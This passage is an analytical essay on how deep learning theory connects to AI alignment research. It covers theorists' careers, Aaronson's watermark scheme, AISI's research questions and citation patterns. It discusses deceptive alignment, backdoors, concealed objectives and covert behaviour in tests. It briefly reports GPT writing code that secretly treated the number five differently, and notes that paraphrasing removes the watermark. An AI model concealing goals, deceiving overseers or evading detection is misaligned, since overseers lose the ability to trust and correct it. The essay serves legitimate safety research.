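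This describes the algorithm but doesn't explain why training finds it rather than a memorized table of answers. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derived the features from gradient descent's tendency to maximize the margin, which is the amount by which the correct answer outscores the best wrong one for weights of a given size. They proved that simplified networks must use Fourier features to reach the largest possible margin. The same approach predicts the features that networks use for other algebraic operations, and these predictions closely match experimental results from Chughtai and colleagues.

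The proof describes where training ends up if it maximizes the margin, but doesn't explain how the features develop along the way. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) addresses this for a two-layer network, predicting that the network learns the waves one at a time, with a pause before each. In a test with numbers modulo 20, whose encoding combined three waves of different strengths, the network learned this way. According to the paper, explaining precisely why Fourier features emerge so widely is still an open problem. Other researchers have found similar features in large language models doing arithmetic.

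Modular addition suits theorists because they can write the task down exactly and list every input. Interpretability researchers had also already found the mechanism that networks learn for it, so the theorists knew what they had to prove. Theorists have neither advantage with a property like honesty, which has no agreed formula and no known mechanism in a large model.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues want many more exchanges of this kind. They think a theory is emerging that would predict the course of training much as mechanics predicts motion, and they call it *learning mechanics*. In their analogy, learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability is its biology. Interpretability has close ties to Anthropic and the AI safety community, as they note, so it is the most direct link between their programme and alignment research.

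Some deep learning theorists offer to help interpretability researchers examine assumptions that often go unstated. For example, researchers who use a linear probe to look for truth assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's activations. Researchers also assume that a mechanism is located in a particular part of the network, that it matters for only a small fraction of inputs, and that complicated computations are built from simpler modules. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold and when they fail. It might also explain why a mechanism forms, which interpretability researchers have studied less than what the finished mechanism does.

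Interpretability researchers give theorists well-defined things to explain, such as Fourier features and the induction circuits that continue repeated text. Simon and colleagues also credit them with paying close attention to the structure of data, which much of classical theory replaced with highly simplified models.

Their argument for safety is fairly modest. They expect governments will need to regulate AI in some form and think this is difficult for a technology that nobody can describe clearly. A good theory could identify the quantities worth measuring. They also argue that even if AI systems work out the theory before people do, people will need a version they can understand to oversee those systems rather than trust them to police themselves.

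They acknowledge that this is far from the questions that worry alignment researchers most. They add a third level of study, model psychology, which covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. Interpretability lies between it and learning mechanics. Much of the theory they review also predicts averages over many weights or examples, which would reveal little about a model that misbehaves only on very rare inputs.

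Simon and colleagues list ten problems that they expect theorists to be able to solve within a decade. None of them is about a model's goals, but one is to determine whether deep networks minimize some precise measure of complexity and, if so, whether it is description length, weight norm or something else. In 2022, Hubinger assumed an answer to that question when arguing that training favours deceptive models.

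## Theorists who moved into alignment work

Theorists who move into alignment research may bring a theorem or proof technique with them, or they may simply be capable people starting on something new. Several of the best-known ones came from computational complexity, the study of how much computation problems require, rather than from the theory of how neural networks learn.

| Person | Earlier field | Position in late 2026 |
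|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Quantum computing, complexity theory | OpenAI Foundation board; adviser to the US government's AI standards centre |
| Scott Aaronson | Quantum complexity theory | University of Texas at Austin, with a group on theory and alignment |
| Boaz Barak | Complexity theory, deep learning theory | Harvard, and OpenAI's alignment team |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Number theory | Joining OpenAI's safety team on a temporary move from academia |

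### Christiano's route from quantum computing

When Christiano was an undergraduate at MIT, his project for one of Aaronson's courses grew into a joint paper on quantum money, a kind of banknote that physics makes impossible to copy. He worked part-time on AI safety during his PhD in quantum computing at Berkeley, then left quantum computing. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also founded ARC.

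Christiano did not bring any of his quantum work into alignment. In *OpenAI!*, the June 2022 blog post announcing his own move, Aaronson gives Christiano most of the credit for bringing "complexity theory intuitions and analogies" into AI safety. His examples are debate and *iterated amplification*, a proposal to train a model on the answers that a person reaches with help from copies of an earlier model. For debate, "analogies" slightly understates the connection, since the PSPACE result is a theorem about an idealized version of the protocol. But Christiano also did early work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. That method draws little on complexity theory, and researchers learned that it worked by trying it.

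Soon after Christiano announced ARC, someone asked him which part of theoretical computer science he expected to be most useful for alignment. He chose learning theory. He thought that any field in which people design and analyse algorithms was also good practice, especially if they have to turn a vague idea into a formal problem. He considered cryptography, algorithmic game theory and online algorithms (which must act before receiving all their input) particularly good. But he expected these fields to help much less than learning theory, especially for someone who only studied them and did no research.

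His later work mostly fits this answer. ARC's backdoor game uses VC dimension and PAC learning, and its negative results come from cryptography. The game also turns a worry about deceptive models into a problem with exact rules, which is the kind of exercise he had in mind. However, ARC's attempts to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights draw more on probability than on learning theory.

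By September 2026, Christiano's posts were mostly about oversight. He advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has worked on evaluating frontier models, and he has joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, along with its Safety and Security Committee. As a government adviser, he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The board's chair cited his technical judgement and government experience as reasons for the appointment.

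### Why Aaronson waited until 2022

Aaronson had known about the people who worried about AI risk since around 2005 but kept his distance. In a 2023 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on alignment research, he said this was because scientists need a clear mathematical theory or some data to make progress on a problem, however important it is. Without either, they can't find out when they are wrong. Quantum computing had a theory for decades with hardly any large experiments, and deep learning had a great deal of data but almost no theory. Alignment had neither, and much of the early work seemed to him like a form of theology, with people reasoning from first principles about a being far cleverer than themselves.

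GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 changed his mind, because researchers could now test safety ideas on real systems. The job offer came about through his blog. When readers asked what it would take for him to work on alignment, he said he would need a technical question that he might be able to answer and had an unusual angle on. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

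Aaronson took a year's leave, which became two, to look for uses of complexity theory in alignment. He began with three possible projects: a theory of how much data a learner needs when a wrong query might kill it, a study of what counts as an explanation of a network's output and how hard it is to find one, and a study of how well a weak agent can check the behaviour of a stronger one. A commenter called Vanessa, evidently Kosoy, replied that she had been thinking about the first for a while without finding an answer she especially liked. Part of the difficulty is computational. A learner can efficiently get close to the best possible long-run performance in safe environments, but doing so in dangerous ones is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists.

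The safety researchers he met were keener on complexity theory than he was. They wanted to discuss whether theorems about interactive proofs, such as IP = PSPACE, could help people check a powerful AI. He answered "maybe, on some level!" but warned that this would take more work.

### A watermark for generated text

Aaronson's best-known work at OpenAI was on a *watermark*, a hidden statistical signal that lets a developer recognize text from its own model. It had little to do with those three projects and arose from his concern that students would use GPT to do their homework and that governments and companies would use it to produce propaganda and spam cheaply.

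To write each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a probability pᵢ for every candidate i and draws one at random. Aaronson's scheme replaces this draw with one that only looks random. A cryptographic function takes a secret key and the last few tokens, and gives each candidate a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The model then chooses the candidate with the largest value of

rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

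If the rᵢ were truly random, this rule would choose each candidate with probability exactly pᵢ. The quantity −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ can be treated as a waiting time that is exponentially distributed with rate pᵢ, and the rule picks the candidate with the shortest wait. The chance that candidate i comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is pᵢ because the probabilities add up to 1. So the watermark doesn't change the probability of any single token choice, and the numbers look random to anyone without the key.

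Someone with the key can recompute r for every token in a text. In text from other sources, r averages about 0.5. In watermarked text, a token to which the model gave probability p has an average r of 1/(1 + p), which is about 0.67 if the model was choosing between two equally likely words. Over 200 such choices, the average for ordinary text would typically fall within about 0.02 of 0.5, so 0.67 would be very strong evidence of a watermark. But if the model gave each token a probability of 99%, the average would be only 0.503, so the watermark is hard to detect in highly predictable text. Paraphrasing the text removes the watermark, because the new words are chosen without the key.

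The scheme is a transfer from theoretical computer science, because it uses pseudorandom functions, a standard tool of cryptography. However, it needs only the model's output probabilities and would work the same way regardless of how training had shaped the model's goals, so it addresses misuse, not deceptive alignment.

Aaronson thinks work on such immediate problems leads towards the larger one. He argued that if developers can't stop GPT from giving advice on making bombs, they have little hope of aligning a superhuman system. He compared this to the P versus NP problem in complexity theory, where researchers have solved many problems that seem to lie on any route to an answer but don't know how much further they have to go.

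The comparison works only if dangerous abilities develop gradually, and he expected that they would. He described GPT's response to a request for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently. GPT wrote a condition named "not five" that was true when the number was five. If models are bad at deception before they are good at it, researchers can practise on the bad attempts. He agreed that the problem would sound impossible if deception appeared suddenly. The tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research in 2025 give his view some support because they detected covert behaviour, but such practice becomes less useful if models learn to notice the tests.

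### Aaronson's group in Texas

Aaronson has since returned to academic life. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he wrote that he had found a few open problems in complexity theory that arise from interpretability, the oversight of strong models and tests for dangerous capabilities. He planned to recruit students to work on them while continuing his work in quantum computing. *Theory and AI Alignment* reports a three-year grant for this from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, he wants the group to serve partly as a consulting shop to which alignment researchers can bring problems in theoretical computer science.

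His paper with Dunbar applies mainstream deep learning theory to ARC's no-coincidence conjecture. He seems to have concluded that complexity theorists can help alignment researchers more by formulating and solving new problems than by supplying existing theorems.

### Barak's two courses

Barak is the only person in the table who had worked on deep learning theory, having coauthored *Deep Double Descent*. His teaching is a fairly good record of how his interests changed.

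In the spring of 2021 Barak taught a seminar on the theory of machine learning, *CS229br Foundations of Deep Learning*. Its schedule begins with classical learning theory and Zhang and colleagues' experiments on random labels, followed by overparameterized linear regression, simplicity bias and the difficulty of learning parity. Preetum Nakkiran and Gal Kaplun, listed first and second on *Deep Double Descent*, were among the teaching fellows. A sister seminar at MIT, Moitra's *Topics in theoretical computer science*, covered implicit regularization and neural tangent kernels. None of the lectures on Barak's schedule was about AI safety as such, though one covered data poisoning and adversarial attacks and Chris Olah gave a guest lecture on interpretability.

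By April 2023, Barak had added a three-hour lecture on AI safety to his course on the foundations of deep learning. In the autumn of 2025 he taught a whole course on the subject, *CS 2881R*, which lists lectures on how developers train language models, attacks on models, written specifications of model behaviour, scheming, interpretability, economics and military uses. The readings include Carlsmith's report on scheming and Langosco and colleagues' work on CoinRun. None of the lectures is about double descent, the neural tangent kernel or generalization bounds.

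The prerequisites hardly changed. Both courses ask for mathematical maturity and proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory. But applicants to the 2025 course had to replicate a version of the emergent misalignment experiments, and a group of students was to present an experiment at each lecture. The 2025 course's official title still begins "Topics in Foundations of ML" (Harvard, 2025).

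In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (Windows on Theory, 2025), Barak told students that the course would focus on measurement and scale. For every safety problem and proposed solution, they should ask whether it would get better or worse as models grew. This emphasis is closer to his earlier work than the list of lectures suggests, since *Deep Double Descent* also relied on measurements across a wide range of model sizes. Some of his questions for the course would also suit a theorist, including how to define scheming precisely, whether making a model robust to attack must make it worse on ordinary inputs, and whether looking inside a model can achieve anything that outside tests can't.

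The course is running again in autumn 2026, with lectures on cyber capabilities, recursive self-improvement and economics. The lectures appear in *ML Theory seminar* (2026), a category of Barak's blog Windows on Theory, above older posts on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics.

Barak's published alignment work at OpenAI is largely experimental. With Wu and other colleagues, he studies *confessions*, which are reports a model produces, separately from its answer, on whether it did what it was supposed to do, and measures how training affects them. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he writes that more capable models have been better aligned by several measures, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes.

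### Checking a stronger system

Complexity theory still shapes how Barak thinks about oversight. In *Thoughts on AI safety* (Windows on Theory, 2023), he drew a general lesson from the field, that verifying is easier than creating. He illustrated it with a rule from Zico Kolter, who now chairs the safety committee that Christiano has joined.

Suppose a person takes time g to solve a problem and time v to check a model's solution, which is right with probability p. If the person always checks the solution and solves the problem from scratch when it is wrong, the average time is v + (1 − p)g. This is less than g when v < pg. If a problem takes an hour to solve and ten minutes to check, the model saves time on average if it is right more than one time in six.

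The calculation assumes that the check never accepts a wrong answer. In many protocols from theoretical computer science, the verifier can make the chance of such a mistake as small as desired by doing more work. Barak acknowledged that nobody had a practical scheme with this property for machine learning systems. So the principle suggests a goal for alignment research, but the theorems behind it don't provide a way to reach it.

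### Who kept using their theory

Some theorists brought their own methods. In 2015, Roger Grosse and James Martens published an approximation to speed up training. Grosse and colleagues later relied on a refinement of it, EK-FAC, to study influence functions in real language models, so this work combines theory and experiment. Daniel Murfet instead helped bring in a whole theory, singular learning theory, which Watanabe had developed.

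For other theorists, there is clear evidence only that they moved. Adam Kalai, a learning theorist, presented the section on evaluation and oversight in *Human-AI Alignment* (2025), a NeurIPS conference tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues that listed his affiliation as OpenAI. The tutorial doesn't show whether he uses learning theory in his work there.

It is too early to know what Tsimerman will contribute to alignment research. He won the Fields Medal in July 2026 for work that included helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, which has no obvious use in alignment. His ability to judge difficult arguments might be more useful to the field than his theorems.

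Barak's published alignment work is mostly empirical, while Murfet has kept working with theory. Aaronson has done both, and Christiano has moved back and forth between them. Where they worked may matter as much as their own preferences. At OpenAI, Christiano helped develop RLHF and Aaronson designed a watermark, both of which people could test on existing models. The papers with the most theorems came from ARC and Aaronson's university group. Debate is an exception, since it came from OpenAI in a paper that included a theorem. There are too few careers here to separate an employer's influence from personal preference.

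### Reasons for moving and reasons for staying

Tsimerman and Aaronson describe very different motives. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that Tsimerman considers AI safety the most important issue of our time. Aaronson admits to an "absolutely terrible track record" of working on things because he feels he ought to, and waited for a puzzle that interested him. His approach makes a theorist more likely to use what they already know, but it also favours problems like those they have solved before.

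Moving can also involve regret. According to the interview podcast TOE, Tsimerman is grieving even as he leaves academia. In *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Barak writes that he shares mathematicians' excitement and grief about how AI is changing their work.

Barak also gives a good argument for leaving some theorists in pure research. It is very hard to predict which pure research will turn out to be useful. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory, which is now the basis of public-key cryptography. Christiano and colleagues' backdoor theorem is a smaller example, since it relies on a 1994 prediction result that long predates the study of backdoors in neural networks.

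Theorists who never consider alignment work have little reason to publish an explanation, so much of what we know about their doubts comes from people who later moved into the field. Aaronson complained about the lack of theory and data, and Barak argued in 2023 that people were wrong to picture a pretrained language model as a single agent. He pointed out that Anthropic had trained a model on about 10^11 tokens of text but used only about 10^5 human judgements for RLHF. If a model's abilities come almost entirely from text written by many different people, there is less reason to expect the model to pursue reward single-mindedly. He also borrowed the phrase "hot mess" from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who had suggested that a highly intelligent system might have no single goal. The argument from the amount of data has since weakened, because developers now also use reinforcement learning to build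 reasoning ability. Barak's 2025 course assigned a paper on this.

Peter Gerdes raised a related doubt in a comment on Aaronson's announcement. He thought talk of alignment wrongly assumed that an AI would have something like consistent beliefs, and he worried more about systems behaving in complicated, buggy ways. He wanted theorists to work out when people can rely on a system instead of trying to match its preferences to ours.

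These cases don't show how often theorists move into alignment. A list of known movers leaves out everyone who stayed, as well as people who moved without attracting attention or tried alignment for a year and went back. It also favours famous people, since newspapers report where a Fields medallist goes but not where most postdocs do. To estimate a rate, someone would have to start with a defined group, such as everyone who published at a particular learning theory conference in 2018, and find out what each person works on now.

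## Shared meetings, research calls and the citation record

A theorist can influence alignment research without changing jobs. Sometimes all it takes is a conversation at a conference, a funder's list of open questions, or a paper that someone in the other field happens to read.

### Meetings and drafts

Deep learning theorists have their own meeting places. Simon and colleagues credit the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing with collaborations and seminars that helped develop the statistical view of deep learning. Theorists from physics meet at recurring events at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, in Aspen and at the Les Houches school. Simon and colleagues' paper began at a retreat paid for by Imbue, the AI company where Simon works.

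AI safety researchers commented on that paper before it came out. Its acknowledgments list 44 people from several overlapping groups, including safety and interpretability researchers. They include Jesse Hoogland, Lauren Greenspan and David Berman. Greenspan and Berman coauthored *Towards worst-case guarantees with scale-aware interpretability* (2026), which Simon and colleagues cite as one of several recent calls for more rigorous foundations for interpretability. Commenting on a draft is weak evidence of influence, but it shows that the two groups read each other's work.

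Double descent reached alignment researchers partly through talks. Hubinger, who posts as evhub, had included it in his talk on *Risks from Learned Optimization* ever since he read the paper by Belkin and colleagues. He was discussing his first post on the subject with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, at NeurIPS, a mainstream machine learning conference, when Shah asked the question that led to *Inductive biases stick around*.

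### The Alignment Project's questions

The Alignment Project, through which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds research, has published a research call that tries to bring the two fields together. Its agenda on learning theory has eight parts, from training dynamics to the foundations of agency. In each part, AISI separates "established subproblems" from new questions "where we are not aware of prior work". Many of the questions start from something theorists already study and add what an alignment researcher would want to know.

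| What theorists study | What AISI asks |
|---|---|
| The inductive bias of SGD | Which optimizers and architectures most strongly tilt a model toward helpful or deceptive behaviour? |
| Why identical architectures can reach different solutions | Which training conditions select for each solution, and can developers detect a bad one early enough to intervene? |
| Critical periods, when a network must develop an ability or be permanently worse at it | Is there a period when a model learns most of its goal-like representations? |
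| Loss of old abilities during later training | How fast do models forget safety constraints, and can theory put an upper limit on the rate? |
| The order in which a network sees its training data | How much does a model's final behaviour vary with that order? |

The first question shows that restating a problem can leave much of the work undone. AISI notes that the literature on the inductive bias of SGD is already large, but the example it gives, by Lesci and others, estimates the bias from tokenization (how a model's text is split into units) rather than from an optimizer or architecture. Optimizers do have different biases. Adam, for instance, doesn't share gradient descent's preference for the maximum margin, but nobody has shown that a wider margin makes a model more or less deceptive. To answer AISI's question directly, researchers could train models that differ only in their optimizer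 and compare how often they deceive, but they would need a set-up in which deception sometimes arises without anyone deliberately introducing it.

The last question is easier to make precise. Suppose developers divide the training data into K slices. AISI defines the "curriculum variance" as the variance in some behaviour when the order of the slices is drawn at random from all K! possibilities. Ten slices have 3,628,800 possible orders, and each needs its own training run. Researchers could estimate the variance from a sample of orders, but even a small sample would be expensive for a large model. AISI therefore asks whether theory can predict or bound this variance from the size of the model and the statistics of the slices.

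Other questions are ordinary deep learning theory. AISI asks what role the random choice of training batches plays in SGD, why some batch sizes and learning rates work better than others, and why normalization layers are so effective. It wants either a good theoretical understanding of these or reasonable assurance that not understanding them is harmless. A theorist could work on one of these questions without changing fields, but the result would no longer count as mainstream theory by the definition used here, because the funder would have a safety motive.

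One of AISI's requests is for results that would fill a gap in an existing alignment theorem. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate assumes that training gets close to an equilibrium, so AISI asks whether learning theory offers a way to detect when models are stuck at a local minimum instead. It also asks for a critical learning rate that would guarantee that debate training converges to an equilibrium in which honesty is the best strategy.

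### How new the new questions are

AISI lists as a new question whether a few large-scale variables could describe the training of a network with billions of parameters, and whether equations for those variables could predict the outcome. This is very close to the programme of Simon and colleagues, who say that the work they review mostly seeks to describe coarse, aggregate statistics of training. Their references go back to a 1995 paper by Saad and Solla that gives an exact solution of this kind for simple multilayer networks. As a follow-up, AISI asks whether such a theory could predict if a training run will recover after someone corrupts the data or tampers with the gradients, which seems less explored.

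Two other new questions are more specific to alignment. The first is whether training passes through phases in which the model has different mesa-objectives, or none, and what developers would have to record during training to reconstruct those objectives afterwards. The second is whether there is a "deceptive-goal indicator", a measurable statistic that correlates with an objective the model is concealing. If one existed, researchers might be able to use scaling laws to forecast the model size at which it would rise sharply. Testing a candidate would require models already known to conceal an objective. Researchers could deliberately train models to do so, but these may not resemble models that learn to do so unintentionally.

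AISI also asks for an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time even if the environment contains irreversible traps and isn't among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy's work inspired this question. The example of the two buttons showed that such an algorithm can exist only if the environments are restricted or the agent gets some help, such as an advisor.

The Alignment Project funded at least one of the results described earlier, ARC's work on estimating a network's average output, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge in their paper. One of them also had a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, and another acknowledges a Department of Energy grant. No question on the learning-theory page closely matches their project. The nearest is a request for a bound on the probability that a model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that get past its safeguards). The Alignment Project's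 funding shows that it supports mathematical work, but isn't evidence that theorists have taken up the questions about SGD.

### References in four documents

Counting references can show how much each field uses the other, provided one also checks what each reference is for. The table below does this for four documents. For the three from the alignment side, it counts mainstream work on neural networks, including some closer to engineering than theory. For the theorists' paper, it counts AI safety work, as well as interpretability work from groups concerned with safety.

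Works are sorted into three levels, from lowest to highest, by how the document uses them. A work is *cited* if the document only names it, recommends it or distinguishes itself from it. It is *argued from* if the document states what the work found or did and bases a claim or question on that. It is *built on* if the document's own method, proof or experiment uses it. A work used in more than one way is counted at the highest level that applies.

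| Document | Works from the other field | Cited | Argued from | Built on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, section on training dynamics | 32 of 39 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Carlsmith, section on simplicity | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues | 16 of 33 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Simon and colleagues | 20 of more than 330 | 7 | 13 | 0 |

Another reader would sort some of these works differently, especially the interpretability papers. The levels of use for Simon and colleagues come from their discussion of other approaches to deep learning. Four documents can only illustrate the method, and these four are of different kinds. An agenda or position paper contains few methods of its own, so little in it could build on other work. The zeros therefore don't show that AISI takes theory less seriously than ARC does.

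The sources in AISI's agenda vary by subject. The section on training dynamics relies heavily on mainstream work, drawing on nine works about critical periods and scaling laws. The section on generalization, which covers how likely models are to become deceptive, mostly cites alignment research, including work by Hubinger, Carlsmith and Kosoy. The agenda cites both literatures but leaves it to applicants to connect them.

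Of the eight works that Wu and colleagues build on, four supplied earlier versions of the algorithm, which tracked only means and variances or covariances, and four supplied rules for choosing a network's initial weights. For networks with tanh activations, Wu and colleagues used *critical initialization*, which sets the spread of the weights and biases so that signals neither die out nor become chaotic as they pass through many layers. This rule comes from the theory of wide random networks. They cite six other works from that theory without building on them, so the theory's only practical contribution to their paper is this rule, which appears in an appendix.

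Only four of their 33 references are to alignment research, and three of those are ARC's own. Another eleven come from general mathematics, statistics and computer science, such as a 1941 paper on the normal distribution and a textbook chapter on cryptography. Someone who looked only for links between alignment and deep learning theory would miss these eleven, a third of the list.

Counting shared references can also mislead. Bibliometricians use this measure, called *bibliographic coupling*, to estimate how closely two papers are related. Wu and colleagues share six references with Simon and colleagues. Five are about wide networks, including the original NTK paper and the book by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, and the sixth is about the word "mechanistic". Simon and colleagues cite none of the four papers behind the estimation algorithm. The measure would therefore mostly reflect theory that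 Wu and colleagues hardly use and miss the work they depend on most.

In the other direction, nearly all of the contact is through interpretability. Simon and colleagues cite 20 safety-related works, and 19 of them concern the internal workings of networks or how these develop. The other is a paper on emergent misalignment, which they mention in connection with model psychology. They cite nothing on deceptive alignment, which is consistent with their view that learning mechanics is far from questions about a model's goals.

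### What citation databases miss

A citation database matches entries in reference lists, so it works badly for forum posts. The forum version of Carlsmith's section on simplicity has no reference list, though it names two works by Mingard and his coauthors. An experiment on functions with binary inputs appears only as a link on the words "this experiment", and a summary of a theorem only as a link on the word "here". A database might find the named works through the full report, but it could easily miss the bare links.

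A citation count would also miss Carlsmith's assessment of the theorem, which gives an upper bound on a function's probability. After reading a forum summary, he suspected that the bound was nearly vacuous, for much the same reason that Valle Pérez and his coauthors had acknowledged, and he found the experiments more substantive. The summary had passed on an important limitation along with the result.

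Forum links provide some of the missing evidence. *Inductive biases stick around* has 21 incoming links, 13 from posts and eight from comments. Seven date from 2021, one from 2022, none from 2023 and four from 2024. Two of the 2024 links are in comments under Belrose and Pope's post on counting arguments. So interest in the post revived when people began arguing about scheming again, more than four years after Hubinger wrote it.

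But all of these links lead to Hubinger's post, not to Belkin and colleagues' paper, so even a database that indexed the forum would have to follow a second link to connect the later discussions to the theory. Counting links can also exaggerate influence, because one of the 21 comes from Hubinger's own earlier post and the list doesn't distinguish people who accepted his argument from people who attacked it.

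Theorists who cite alignment work face a milder form of the same problem. Of the 20 safety-related entries in Simon and colleagues' list, one is a LessWrong post by Hoogland and others, and six are articles in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability. A database limited to journals and conference proceedings would miss all seven, about a third of the 20.

The reference lists in formal papers also need cleaning up. Simon and colleagues list the paper by Soudry and colleagues twice, as 2018a and 2018b. Simon and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both cite a paper by Lee and others, but it appears as a 2017 preprint in one list and a 2018 conference paper in the other. Software that treated these as different works would find five shared references instead of six.

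## Why many results do not carry over

Alignment researchers cite a lot of theory that they never build on. Often the theory is sound but addresses a related question instead of theirs. The difference between the two questions is easiest to see in which inputs the theory covers.

### When deployment changes the inputs

A generalization bound covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data. To extend it to deployment, we also need to know how much more common each input becomes there. If none becomes more than C times as common, then

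error in deployment ≤ C × error on inputs like the training data,

because each mistake counts at most C times as much as before. Suppose a model gets 0.1% of ordinary inputs wrong and C is 500. Its error in deployment could then be as high as 50%. This can really happen. If all the model's mistakes concern one kind of request that made up a thousandth of the training inputs, and half of its users now make that request, it will be wrong half the time.

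To guarantee an error of at most 1% after such a change, developers would need an error of at most 0.002% beforehand. Confirming that with 95% confidence takes about 150,000 random tests with no mistakes.

The bound depends on C, the largest ratio of an input's probability at test time to its probability in training. If some test inputs never occur in training, C is infinite and there is no bound. This was true of CoinRun until Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, which reduced C to 50. The same fix doesn't work for a deceptive model, because developers don't know which cue would make it defect and so can't add that cue to the training data.

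Developers can reduce the mismatch by continuing to train a model on the inputs it receives in deployment. AISI points out that this guarantees good behaviour only on average. A model that makes a million decisions a day and gets one in 100,000 wrong will make ten mistakes daily, which may be fine for a chatbot but not if a single mistake could be catastrophic. AISI asks whether a similar method could work on the actions a model is considering, before it takes them.

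### Networks with equal test scores

Two models trained on the same data can get the same test score and still behave differently on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data.

One of their illustrations is a standard epidemic model. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each case infects per day and D is the number of days a case stays infectious. With β = 0.6 and D = 2, cases grow by about 10% a day. With β = 0.15 and D = 20, they grow just as fast. The two epidemics look the same in early data, but infections peak at about 1.5% of the population in the first and 30% in the second.

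The team, mostly at Google, looked for the same problem in deep learning by training networks that differed only in small choices such as the random seed. They confirmed that the networks had nearly equal test scores, then compared them on *stress tests*, whose inputs differ from the training data in some chosen way. The table gives the average accuracy for two image networks, with the standard deviation across training runs in brackets. BiT is a larger network that the team fine-tuned 30 times from the same pretrained starting point.

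| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 30 BiT networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

All the networks did worse on the altered images, but the differences between them matter more here. Two ResNets that tie on ordinary images could easily be three points apart on pixelated ones, and their ordinary scores hardly help predict which will do better. A generalization bound that depends only on the training setup and the error rate would be the same for all 50 networks.

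Their language experiment is closer to alignment. They pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to be alike, so some of the difference came from pretraining.

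Safety training shows similar variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small Llama model fine-tuned on the same data could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the random seed. This was the most extreme case, and some of the gap may come from randomness in how the models generated their answers.

There is also evidence that larger models vary less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones did not. Simon and colleagues review experiments in which image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

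Fehlauer and colleagues found that models converged on average across words, which is encouraging for anyone who wants one theory to cover many models. But the models converged more slowly and less reliably on rare words, so models that give similar results on ordinary text could still behave very differently in rare situations.

### Averages and particular behaviours

Alignment researchers also want to know whether a particular behaviour will appear, and why, while theorists tend to predict other quantities. Scaling laws, for example, relate a language model's average loss to its size and the amount of training data. The relationship is very regular, although no theory can yet reliably derive its exponents.

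An average over many training runs may not describe any single model. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that runs with different seeds can split into two groups, one that learns a skill and one that doesn't. Suppose 30% of runs produce a model that solves a task 95% of the time, and the rest produce one that solves it 5% of the time. The average score is 32%, though no model scores that. If the share of successful runs rises gradually to 60% as models grow, the average climbs smoothly to 59%, but a developer who trains one model at each size may see a sudden jump or no change.

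*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed this up with ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The sudden gains came when a model learned the attention patterns the task required. If a tendency to deceive developed in the same way, even a perfect theory of the average would give a developer with one model only the probability that it had the tendency. To find out whether it did, the developer would still have to look inside the model or test it.

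Predicting a behaviour also requires a definition that a theorist can use. Simon and colleagues remark that people invented deep learning because it is so hard to write functions such as one that tells dogs from cats using pixel values. Defining honesty in this way would be even harder.

A theory can correctly predict a model's output without explaining why the model produced it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an engineer who trains a model with labels that are always right. The model might still learn to predict the label the engineer would give instead of the correct label, and the two would differ only on code designed to fool the engineer. A lemma in the paper extends this to any two goals that training doesn't distinguish, as in CoinRun, but doesn't address how likely the model is to learn the wrong one. The neural tangent kernel doesn't help either,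 because it assigns probabilities to outputs and not to the reasons behind them.

### Training in several stages

Most of the theorems described so far concern fairly simple models trained once, on a fixed set of labelled examples. Developers of current assistants pretrain a model on text, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own answers. As the model's answers change during training, so does the data it learns from. Soudry and colleagues' maximum-margin theorem assumes a fixed dataset, so it doesn't apply directly to the reinforcement learning stage.

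AISI asks whether theories of supervised learning can extend to reinforcement learning, and says it knows of no prior work on the question. Simon and colleagues also treat it as open.

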